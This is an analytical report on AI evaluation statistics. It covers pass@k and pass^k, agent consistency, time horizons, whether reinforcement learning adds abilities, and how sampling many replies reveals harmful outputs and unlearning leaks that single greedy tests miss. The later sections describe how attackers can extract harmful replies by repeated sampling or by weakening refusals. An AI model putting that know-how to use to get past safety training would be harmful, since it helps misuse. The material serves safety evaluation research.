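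Laboratories do not always follow this logic. Anthropic tested how well a version of Opus 5 with reduced harmlessness training could plan and run two simulated political influence campaigns. It ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reported medians of 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32 at the highest level. A median describes a typical run fairly, but someone who ran the campaign eight times could keep the best plan. The first median would still be 23.5 if the top three runs had all scored 32.

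The number of attempts varies widely within the same card. Gray Swan's benchmark stops at 15, the browser tests allow 10 per scenario, and Shade gets 200. Anthropic says the new benchmark gives more information at low attempt counts, but that reason concerns telling models apart. None of these limits comes with an estimate of how many tries a real attacker would get. A decision-maker should set k to the number of tries an attacker can make before someone notices. Defenders rarely know that number, so a curve over many values of k is more useful than a single point.

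A coding tool that tests its own programs can also benefit from repeated attempts, but how much depends on how reliably its tests reject wrong programs. Suppose each attempt is right 10% of the time, which gives a pass@50 of 99.5%, and the tool keeps trying until a program passes its tests. If the tests accept every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones, they will accept on average 10 correct and 4.5 wrong programs in every 100 attempts. About 31% of the programs the tool delivers will therefore be wrong. Allowing more attempts makes the tool more likely to deliver something, but doesn't change the share that is wrong.

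No one picks out the good runs of an unattended agent, so pass@1 is the right figure if it has to complete a single job. If it has to complete a hundred similar jobs without a failure, the right figure is pass^100. For a 90% chance of doing that, it needs a success rate of about 99.9% on each job. Pass^k counts even one harmless failure in a hundred as a complete loss, so it suits work where a single failure does serious damage or is hard to undo.

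Multiplying probabilities in this way assumes that failures are independent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends reporting all-of-k results, but also cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If two agents each fail 10% of the time, using one as a backup for the other cuts failures to 1% only if their failures are independent. With two copies of one model, the rate could be close to 10%.

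### Measuring how consistent agents are

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents have become more dependable as they have become more accurate. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as web research and work with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

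Their measure of outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs that succeed on task t. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs of five or in one of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three or two. With their true probabilities in the formula, Model A would score 0 and Model B would score 1. Five runs make agents look slightly steadier than they are, since a task with exactly even chances gets an average of 0.2.

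Outcome consistency was low for every model. Rabanser and colleagues combined it with other measures, including whether agents took similar steps and used similar resources on each run, whether rewording the instructions changed the result, and whether an agent's stated confidence matched its success. The overall score improved only a little over 24 months of releases, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Recent models estimated their own success rates more accurately and coped well with faults such as a tool that stopped responding, but many still did worse when the request was reworded.

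Part of the lag in consistency may come from how it is calculated. When an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to about 0, although it has become more useful. Its pass^5 rises from 0 to 3%. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. Smaller models may also have more tasks that they fail every time, which would raise their consistency scores. A buyer therefore needs to see either consistency alongside accuracy or pass^k, which is lower whether an agent fails a task every time or only sometimes.

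The five runs also measured different kinds of variation in different models. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, so that only rounding and similar effects would change the outcome. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran with their defaults, but they were still generally more reliable. Customers who use the other models at a higher temperature may see more variation than there was in these tests.

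Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score as well, but keep it out of the overall average. Their reason is that safety violations are rare events in the tail, and averaging would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. They want deployers to treat safety as a separate hard limit. The score is

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

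with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. This formula is itself an average, so it has the same weakness. An agent with a 1% chance of the worst kind of violation scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits minor violations 4% of the time. The two numbers that go into the product tell a decision-maker more than the product does. In the τ-bench tests, the newest models had the fewest violations and severe ones were rare, with incorrect charges and refunds the most common problem.

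How much this matters depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant and still be unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

The best-known measure of AI agents' progress is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. In their November 2026 post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment,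 Shetty and colleagues estimate that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

A model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. In 2025 METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). If the same ratio, about 5.5, held for today's best models, their 50% horizon of 27 hours would imply an 80% horizon of roughly five hours. This is a rough extrapolation, because the ratio differs from model to model.

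The curve shows why the gap is so wide. If t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve, then

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

The 80% horizon is h divided by 4 to the power 1/b. GPT-5's two figures imply that b is about 0.8. With b this low, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small increase in the required success rate shortens the horizon a lot. On this curve, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds. That estimate is unreliable because it extends a fitted curve far from the two points, but it shows that a 50% horizon is little assurance to someone who needs near-certainty.

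The choice of threshold can also change the ranking. According to the same post, xAI's Grok 4 had a longer 50% horizon than OpenAI's o3, at 1 hour 50 minutes against 1 hour 32 minutes. But Grok 4 was behind at 80%, where o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the pre-GPT-5 record of 20 minutes. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon* attributed the wide gap between Grok 4's two horizons to odd failures on tasks of very different lengths, including some that take a person only seconds. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon.

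Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose steadily outside that range. It therefore increased much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in time. GPT-5's 80% horizon lies between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small change in success rate can move the horizon a long way.

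The time horizons are less certain than their trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the mix of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human task times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3.

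A time horizon also doesn't distinguish Model A from Model B. A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean even odds on every task, or certain success on half of them. The commenter on Opus 4.5 saw signs of the second pattern, because the model did poorly on two-to-four-hour tasks, which were mostly about cybersecurity. With such a model, a company could trust it with much longer jobs than its 80% horizon suggests if the work resembles the tasks it always solves, but otherwise couldn't trust it even with short ones.

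Planners should choose a success-rate threshold based on how much harm a failure would do and how hard it would be to spot, as a reader's comment on *METR Time Horizons* suggests. A programmer who can run a test in a minute loses little when half of the attempts fail. An operator who wants a hundred unattended jobs in a row to succeed needs something like a 99.9% horizon, which METR's set of about 230 tasks is far too small to measure.

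## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make existing ones more frequent?

In reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, a model attempts many problems and a program marks each attempt, for example by comparing the final answer with the correct one or running tests on code. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more probable and attempts like the failed ones less probable. This usually raises pass@1 by a lot, but researchers disagree about whether it lets a model solve problems it could not solve before.

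Pass@1 can rise without the model finding any new solutions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts, so its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@100 is 99.4%. If training raises the success rate on one problem to 60% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 30% and pass@100 falls to about 50%. On a graph of pass@k against k, the trained model's curve starts above that of the base model (the model before this training) and crosses below it as k grows.

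A common training method, GRPO, favours problems that the model already solves sometimes. It samples a group of attempts at one problem and gives each attempt a learning signal of

(its reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If every attempt in a group fails, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, as Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts gives no training signal 98% of the time.

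### Base models that overtake trained ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions trained by reinforcement learning. It used six maths benchmarks, from the school problems of GSM8K to the AIME 2024 competition, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models led with one sample per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Tests on programming and on maths problems with pictures, which mostly started from models that already followed instructions, gave similar curves.

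The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it along the way:

| Training steps | Problems used in training: pass@1 / pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% / 67.2% | 10.2% / 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% / 66.3% | 25.1% / 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% / 65.3% | 27.1% / 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% / 64.3% | 28.3% / 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes correct solutions more frequent but adds no fundamentally new reasoning, and that the base model's abilities limit the trained model's. On AIME 2024, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 problems, all of which were among the 23 its base model solved. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did raise the whole curve.

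The claim that the base model could already produce all of the trained model's reasoning rests partly on thin evidence, a comparison of token probabilities for just two problems. The base model also did not overtake the models trained with all six algorithms the researchers compared. The one trained with Reinforce++ was still slightly ahead at k = 256 on all three sets of problems.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an experiment, costing about three dollars, in which training raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Verma considered this decisive for that set-up and cancelled a longer training run. But the test had only 30 problems, so the drop in pass@64 means that the model solved 19 problems instead of 20. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 27% chance of failing all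 64, so the loss of one problem could easily be due to chance. The trained model also solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed to solve, which fits Verma's reading, but ten is also a small sample.

### Training on problems the base model fails

Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities if training goes on long enough. Their method, ProRL, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for many more steps than usual, on a wide range of tasks. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, and they periodically reset that copy so the model could keep changing. The gains they reported were on tasks where the base model was weak, such as puzzles made of letters on a grid.

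*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ProRL models with their base model question by question, using up to 16,384 samples on some tasks. On three kinds of puzzle, ProRL still solved more questions than the base model at the largest number of samples shown. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly in one attempt, against 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On that task, training made correct answers much more frequent but did not let the model solve any questions that the base model couldn't.

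Across all 3,404 questions, ProRL's second version solved 48 that the base model never solved, and failed 175 that the base model did solve. Of the 48, 39 were outside maths. Even two identical models would differ on some questions by luck, but the gains and losses would be roughly equal, and 48 against 175 is far too uneven to be luck. Four people worked on both the paper and ProRL, so they had no obvious reason to play down ProRL's gains.

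ProRL's progress also stalled after 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (2025) restarted it by sampling 512 attempts per problem instead of 16, though the final maths score was only 0.8 points higher than with longer ProRL training. This fits the way GRPO learns, which is by comparing the rewards of different attempts at the same problem. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 512 attempts include at least one success 40% of the time, compared with 1.6% for 16 attempts.

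The clearest case of a new ability comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a small programming language based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tapes. In one family of problems, the program must accept tapes that contain a particular colour pattern. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a pass@128 of 0% on these problems.

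Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress because every attempt failed. So the researchers first rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct, but the model could now learn from those few successes with a pass-or-fail reward. After the switch to that reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly, and the final model solved all of the test problems.

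The family has 100 test problems, so failing all 128 attempts at each would make 12,800 failures. That puts the original model's average success rate below about 0.02%, with 95% confidence. A model that goes from that rate to full success has, for any practical purpose, gained a new ability, even if the original model would eventually have found a solution by chance.

The ability was narrow, since the training and test problems came from the same templates. In separate experiments with programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder versions of familiar problems and new combinations of practised skills, but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution. The partial marks also showed which failed programs were closer to working, whereas the maths training that Yue and colleagues studied rewarded only correct final answers, so the two results do not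 contradict each other.

The model's earlier training may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@k at large k when the model had first learned from worked solutions to the same problems. Without that step, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. But the maths models in Yue's study also went straight from base model to reinforcement learning, and their pass@k curves still crossed those of the base models. Some of the curves crossed only when k was in the hundreds, so a gain at k = 32 does not rule out a crossing at larger k.

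### Which crossings are statistically real?

Two pass@k curves can cross by chance. Separate error bars at each k can't show whether a crossing is real, because estimates at neighbouring k reuse the same samples, so their errors tend to be correlated. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, compares the two models on the same problems and calculates a confidence band for the whole curve of differences. A crossing counts as real only if the trained model is clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one.

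Of nine publicly available trained models, evaluated with the usual limits on answer length, only one had a crossing that passed this test. It passed narrowly, and failed after a correction for the number of comparisons. Four of the nine models came from Yue's study, and the curves for all four crossed visibly, between k = 25 and k = 74.

A test can fail to detect a crossing that exists. Yang estimates that the test of ProRL with a 16,000-token limit had only a 21% chance of detecting an effect of the size the data suggested. Adding problems would raise that chance much more than taking extra samples per problem, for the same reason that extra draws cannot make up for too few prompts in a benchmark average.

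The length limit can create or hide a crossing, because an answer cut off before its conclusion counts as wrong. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 31% of the base model's answers and 12% of those from DeepScaleR, a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters. On the same 1,000 problems, the two models' curves did not cross at 8,000 tokens. They crossed at 16,000 and 32,000, but only the crossing at 32,000 had statistical support.

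Yang then used the 32,000-token limit on 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data:

| Trained model | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 | Crossing supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason, 7 billion | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
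| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

For the larger models, the base and trained models' curves may cross at a higher number of samples. Using far more samples per question, Wu and colleagues found that Skywork-OR1 solved 26 questions that its base model did not, but failed on 86 that the base model solved.

In a controlled experiment, Yang trained one small model in several ways and tested each version on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 samples on the hard ones. All four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around k = 200, though only one of the four crossings met the strict standard. At k = 4,096, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while a version trained on worked solutions solved 24 more. The GRPO versions' losses are small compared with the gain at k = 1, which was 23 points for one of them.

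Yang traces the crossings to a small group of problems that the base model solved at least once and the trained model never solved. For each of the two smaller models, the group contained 33 of the 1,060 problems. Removing these problems eliminates the crossings, but at k = 128 this is true by definition, because they are all the problems that only the base model solved. Chance also puts some problems in the group. ProRL failed every attempt on 44% of the problems that the base model had solved exactly once in 128 attempts, but an unchanged model with a 1-in-128 chance of success per attempt would fail every attempt on 37%.

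Other evidence for the explanation is stronger. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. In an earlier test, 13 of the 22 problems that apparently became unsolvable after ProRL were still unsolved after 4,352 attempts each. The trained models usually finished their answers to such problems, but more than half of the attempts ended in the same wrong answer.

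### What large-k results can prove

In maths, an attempt can reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Real models' odds are different because their wrong answers cluster on a few plausible numbers. Guessing probably helps base models more than models trained with reinforcement learning, because their more varied answers give them more chances to be right by luck. In Yang's controlled experiment, the base model gave about 18 different answers per problem, and the GRPO versions gave about four.

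Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to problems that the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME, after they removed easily guessed problems, the counts were five of six and four of six. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain most of the base models' successes on hard problems. They could still affect the comparison, because whether the base model overtakes the trained model as attempts increase often depends on a few problems. Code is a better test, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and Yue and colleagues found base models overtaking trained ones there too. Yang found no cases of this on two sets of short programming tasks with an 8,000-token limit, but tested different models.

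No finite number of attempts can show that an ability is absent. If a model fails a problem 1,024 times, its success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Yang compares success rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Both would usually give no successes in 256 attempts, but over 4,096 attempts the first gives a 98% chance of at least one success and the second a 4% chance. Language models also normally give every possible text a nonzero probability, so "the base model could already do this" is true of almost anything unless the claim includes a number of attempts.

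A fall in pass@k does not prove that the model has lost knowledge, either. In one geometry problem, a trained model worked out the correction it needed, then dropped it and gave its usual wrong answer, which appeared in 125 of 128 attempts. The model still had the knowledge, but sampling almost never produced a correct answer.

To compensate for lost variety, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its token choices were as varied as the base model's, and it still trailed the base model. But varied tokens don't guarantee varied answers, since Wu and colleagues found that ProRL made token choices more varied on average while making final answers much less varied. Rewording the question might be a better way to look for lost solutions, since Le and colleagues give an example in which each rewording led a model to a different method.

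### Judging hidden ability from pass@1

The evidence supports a limited version of each side's claim. Pass-or-fail training on maths mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, and sometimes stops the model from finding a few of them. Manufactoria shows that reinforcement learning can also teach a model to reliably solve problems it had never been observed to solve, at least when partial marks lead it to its first correct answers. None of these models had more than 32 billion parameters, so the size of both effects in today's leading models is unknown.

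A low pass@1 does not show that a model lacks an ability. In Yue's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B solved about 10% of the training problems on the first attempt before reinforcement learning, and 67% within 256 attempts. After 450 steps of training, it solved 42.5% on the first attempt. If the problems had been dangerous tasks, a safety assessor who saw only the 10% figure would have missed both what an attacker could already get by trying many times and how quickly training could make first-attempt success much more common.

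A rise in pass@1 after training matters most with attackers who can't recognise a successful answer, because others could already have got one from the earlier model by trying repeatedly. If a developer releases both the base and the trained model, an assessor needs to test both, because each may solve problems that the other almost never does.

Even a pass@k of zero offers limited reassurance about a model that outsiders can train further. An assessor would also have to train the model on the task, with partial marks where possible, for long enough to see whether it learns. In the Manufactoria experiment, an assessor who stopped after 400 steps of pass-or-fail training would have recorded a success rate below 1%.

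## Has testing one output per prompt made models look safer than they are?

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with crime, violence and other serious harm. To check this training, evaluators often send a model a few hundred harmful requests, take one greedy reply to each, and count the replies that comply. If a model refuses a request in 99 of 100 sampled replies, its greedy reply will probably be a refusal too, and the test will record no problem.

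Researchers have known since 2023 that refusals can depend on decoding settings. Angell and colleagues recount that Huang, Gupta and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, got models to answer harmful requests just by searching over these settings. Angell and colleagues then kept the settings fixed and measured the effect of repeated sampling alone.

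### Ten thousand replies to the same request

Angell and colleagues used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. One asks for an email that would trick people into giving away their bank details. None of the requests contained a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers took one greedy reply to each request, then sampled 10,000 replies at temperature 1. A small language model trained to grade replies to such requests gave each reply a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and replies scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

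| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the greedy test found a harmful reply to one request and repeated sampling found them for 56.

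The greedy test was also a poor way to rank the models, because four of the five gave only one to five harmful greedy replies, too few to separate them. The order of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B depended on the number of samples. On a subset of 100 requests with 100 samples each, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of requests and Qwen to 17%. Llama became the worse only after about 1,000 samples per request. Qwen seems to fail on fewer requests, but more often on each, while Llama has rare failures on many more. Someone who tries a request 100 times is therefore more likely to get a harmful reply from Qwen, but someone who tries 10,000 times is more likely to get one from Llama. The other three models kept their places, with Llama-3.2-1B the worst in both columns and Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B the best.

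All five models are small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and they answered single questions without reasoning first. Today's leading models are much larger, usually reason before they answer, and may run behind separate filters, so the gap could be quite different for them. Testing them in the same way would take 3.13 million replies per model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes another obstacle for outsiders, which is that companies often suspended accounts that sent harmful requests. Angell and colleagues have a more efficient way to estimate such probabilities, but it needs access to the model's weights, which only the developer has if the model is closed.

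### What a single user gets

The right-hand column counts the requests that can produce a harmful reply, but gives little idea of how often they do. A request that gets a harmful reply 1 time in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 samples, yet a person who sends it once will almost certainly get a refusal. A model that complied with each request once in 7,400 tries would also score about 74% in that column, although its replies would be harmful far less often than Llama's 1.6% under greedy decoding.

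Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured both. Most of their paper concerns attacks, but they also sent 100 harmful requests to several small models without any changes to the wording. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful reply, with sampling at temperature 1:

| Replies per request | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
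|---|---|---|
| One greedy reply | 8% | 16% |
| One sampled reply | 7% | 12% |
| 10 sampled replies | 16% | 31% |
| 100 sampled replies | 35% | 56% |
| 1,000 sampled replies | 51% | 71% |

(Llama's greedy score is ten times as high as in the first table because the requests came from another benchmark and the threshold for a harmful reply was lower.)

Across all the experiments, including those with attacks, 16.4% of greedy replies and 14.1% of single sampled replies counted as harmful, a difference that could be due to chance. For these models, the greedy test gave a fair estimate of how often a single reply would be harmful, but it greatly understated how many requests would get a harmful reply after repeated sampling.

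Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, seem to contradict this. They sampled 1,024 replies to a harmful request from each of three older models, and each time the sampled replies were more harmful on average than the greedy reply. But each comparison covers only one request. When the greedy reply is a clean refusal with a score near zero, the sampled average can hardly be lower. A whole benchmark will also include requests where the greedy reply complies and many of the sampled ones refuse, so that the sampled average is lower than the greedy score.

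A company with millions of users will see some of the rare harmful replies. One person trying to misuse a hosted service may be suspended before getting one. Someone who runs an open model privately can sample 10,000 replies without being noticed, but they can also weaken the model's refusals directly, as Angell and colleagues did to make their estimates with less compute.

### Are three samples enough?

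Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, recommend much less sampling. They drew one to five replies per prompt from four small models. The share of prompts with a harmful reply rose most between one reply and about three, so they conclude that around three replies are enough to reveal most of the observable vulnerability.

The word "observable" matters here, because nobody can observe a failure in this experiment that does not appear within five samples. Diminishing returns are also guaranteed by arithmetic. If a prompt's harm probability is p, the chance that the nth sample is the first harmful one is

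p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

which shrinks with every extra sample, whatever p is. A flattening curve therefore does not show that most failures have come to light. Three samples would find a failure with a probability of 1 in 1,000 only 0.3% of the time, and five samples 0.5% of the time. With Llama 3.1 8B, even ten samples found harmful replies to fewer than half of the requests that 1,000 samples did.

Luo and Gowda also had little data. With three samples per prompt, they recorded 16 harmful outputs from distilgpt2 and four from Gemma. They used simple rules to classify outputs as harmful, for example by looking for refusals or for text that reads like instructions. Sampling three outputs instead of one helps find common failures for little extra compute, but it is still very likely to miss the rare ones that made up most of Angell and colleagues' results.

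### A judge that is almost always right

Taking more samples also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model refuses a request every time, and the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000. Over 10,000 replies, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%, the same as the chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 harmful reply. So 63% of the requests that the model always refuses would count as failures. With one reply per request, the same judge would have about a 3% chance of making any mistakes across 313 requests.

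Very few false alarms by the judge could produce the figures in the first table. If they were equally likely on every request, a rate of 1 in 50,000 would account for all of Olmo-3-7B's 17.9%, and a rate of 1 in 7,400 for all of Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0%. If the rate were also the same for every model, false alarms could explain at most 17.9% for Llama too, and most of its 74.0% would have to be real. But the rate differs between models, because style affects the judge's verdicts and models phrase their half-refusals differently.

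How far to trust a flag depends on how common real failures are. If p is the probability of a harmful reply, f is the judge's false-alarm rate, and the judge catches every harmful reply, then

share of flags that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a judge catches every failure but also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 acceptable outputs. If 10% of outputs are failures, 99.9% of its flags are correct. If only 1 in 100,000 outputs is a failure, 9% of its flags are correct. A judge that works well on common failures can therefore be unreliable on the rare ones that repeated sampling is meant to find.

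Ordinary validation cannot rule out a low rate of false alarms. If people check 1,000 safe replies and find that the judge flagged none of them, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30 in 10,000 safe replies. Angell and colleagues used a previously published judge. They acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, but report neither a false-alarm rate nor a human check of the replies it flagged.

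Beyer and colleagues made such a check, using the same benchmark's judge with a lower threshold of 0.5. Two people read 400 flagged replies from runs with different models and attacks. The judge was correct for 59% of the flagged greedy replies, and for 54% of the cases where it had flagged only one of many sampled replies. Lone flags were therefore only slightly less reliable than flags on greedy replies, and both were often wrong.

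The effect of sampling survives this error rate. As a harsh test, suppose that each of the requests in Llama 3.1 8B's 71% rested on a single flag, and that 46% of those flags were wrong. That leaves 38%, against about 9% for greedy replies after the same kind of correction. Lone flags among 1,000 replies may be less trustworthy than those the two readers checked, but many requests will also have had more than one flag. Beyer and colleagues made their own correction for runs with attacks, and the sampled success rates barely fell because most successful runs contained several flagged replies. (Their corrected greedy rates are about 79% of the original ones, although the text gives 59% as the multiplier. Using 59% would widen the gap between greedy and sampled results.)

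*A Coin Flip for Safety* found judges much less reliable. It collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models, most of them under attack, and tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average the judges did little better than guessing, and even when all four agreed, they could be wrong.

The result overstates the problem for everyday use. The StrongREJECT judge had already flagged all 6,642 replies, so the set leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. But flagged replies decide whether a request counts as a failure when one harmful reply in 10,000 is enough. The human labellers also counted a reply as harmful if it partly complied, even if its information was wrong, so some of the confirmed failures would have been of no use to a criminal.

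The paper recommends waiting for several flagged replies before counting a request as a failure. If flags were right 54% of the time and their errors were independent, three flags would include at least one truly harmful reply 90% of the time. But the same odd phrasing can fool a judge repeatedly, so errors on the same request are probably related, which would make the real figure lower. A more direct remedy is to have people read the flagged replies. One confirmed harmful reply is enough to count a request as a failure, so for Llama-3.1-8B the evaluators could start by reading one flagged reply for each of the about 230 requests that counted as failures. They would need to read more replies to a request only if the first was harmless.

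### When a model seems to have forgotten

Greedy tests have had a similar weakness in research on unlearning. Unlearning means training a model to lose specified knowledge, such as private details, copyrighted text or information about weapons, while keeping the rest. Evaluators then ask about the removed material and usually check one greedy answer per question.

Scholten and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each question instead of one. One of the models they tested was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the question's keyword, such as a character's name. The greedy answers suggested that the knowledge was gone.

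To turn a count of leaks into a guarantee, they calculated an upper bound on the leak probability, which is the highest probability compatible with so few leaks at 99% confidence. If none of the 1,024 answers leaks, the bound is 0.45%. For 38% of the questions, the bound was above 10%.

The bound is higher than the observed rate. With 1,024 answers, it passes 10% when about 81 of them, or 8%, contain the keyword. So for more than a third of the questions, at least one answer in about twelve named what the model was supposed to have forgotten. An ordinary user could see this within a few tries, which makes it a much more serious failure of greedy testing than missing a harmful reply that appears once in 10,000. The experiment can't show how much of this was memory, because a keyword can also appear in a lucky guess or a wrong answer, and Scholten and colleagues had no comparison model that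 had never seen the books.

Their results on a second benchmark, TOFU, were kinder to greedy testing. TOFU consists of questions about 200 invented authors, so a model can know the answers only if someone has trained it on them. Two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and gradient difference, scored 0.32 and 0.33 for leakage with greedy decoding, and the average over sampled answers matched those scores. As with the harmful requests, one greedy answer gave a good estimate of the average. It did not show the spread, which was considerable for both methods. Scholten and colleagues therefore propose a score that combines the two:

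mean leakage + 2 × standard deviation

A model that leaks everything in 10% of answers and nothing in the rest scores 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.7. If it leaks everything in 0.1% of answers, it scores only 0.06, so the score is still insensitive to very rare leaks.

The use of ROUGE-L to measure leakage on TOFU is a bigger problem. ROUGE-L scores an answer by how many words it shares, in the same order, with the correct one. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, point out that TOFU's correct answers are whole sentences in which only a few words are secret. One question asks for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date. The right answer is Moshe Ben-David. A model that restated the question and answered "Amos Golan" repeated 10 of the 13 words in the correct sentence. ROUGE-L would give it a high leakage score even though it had revealed nothing.

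### The most revealing of k answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues wanted to know how leakage grows when someone keeps asking. Their measure takes k sampled answers to a question, gives each a leakage score S between 0 and 1, and keeps the highest:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

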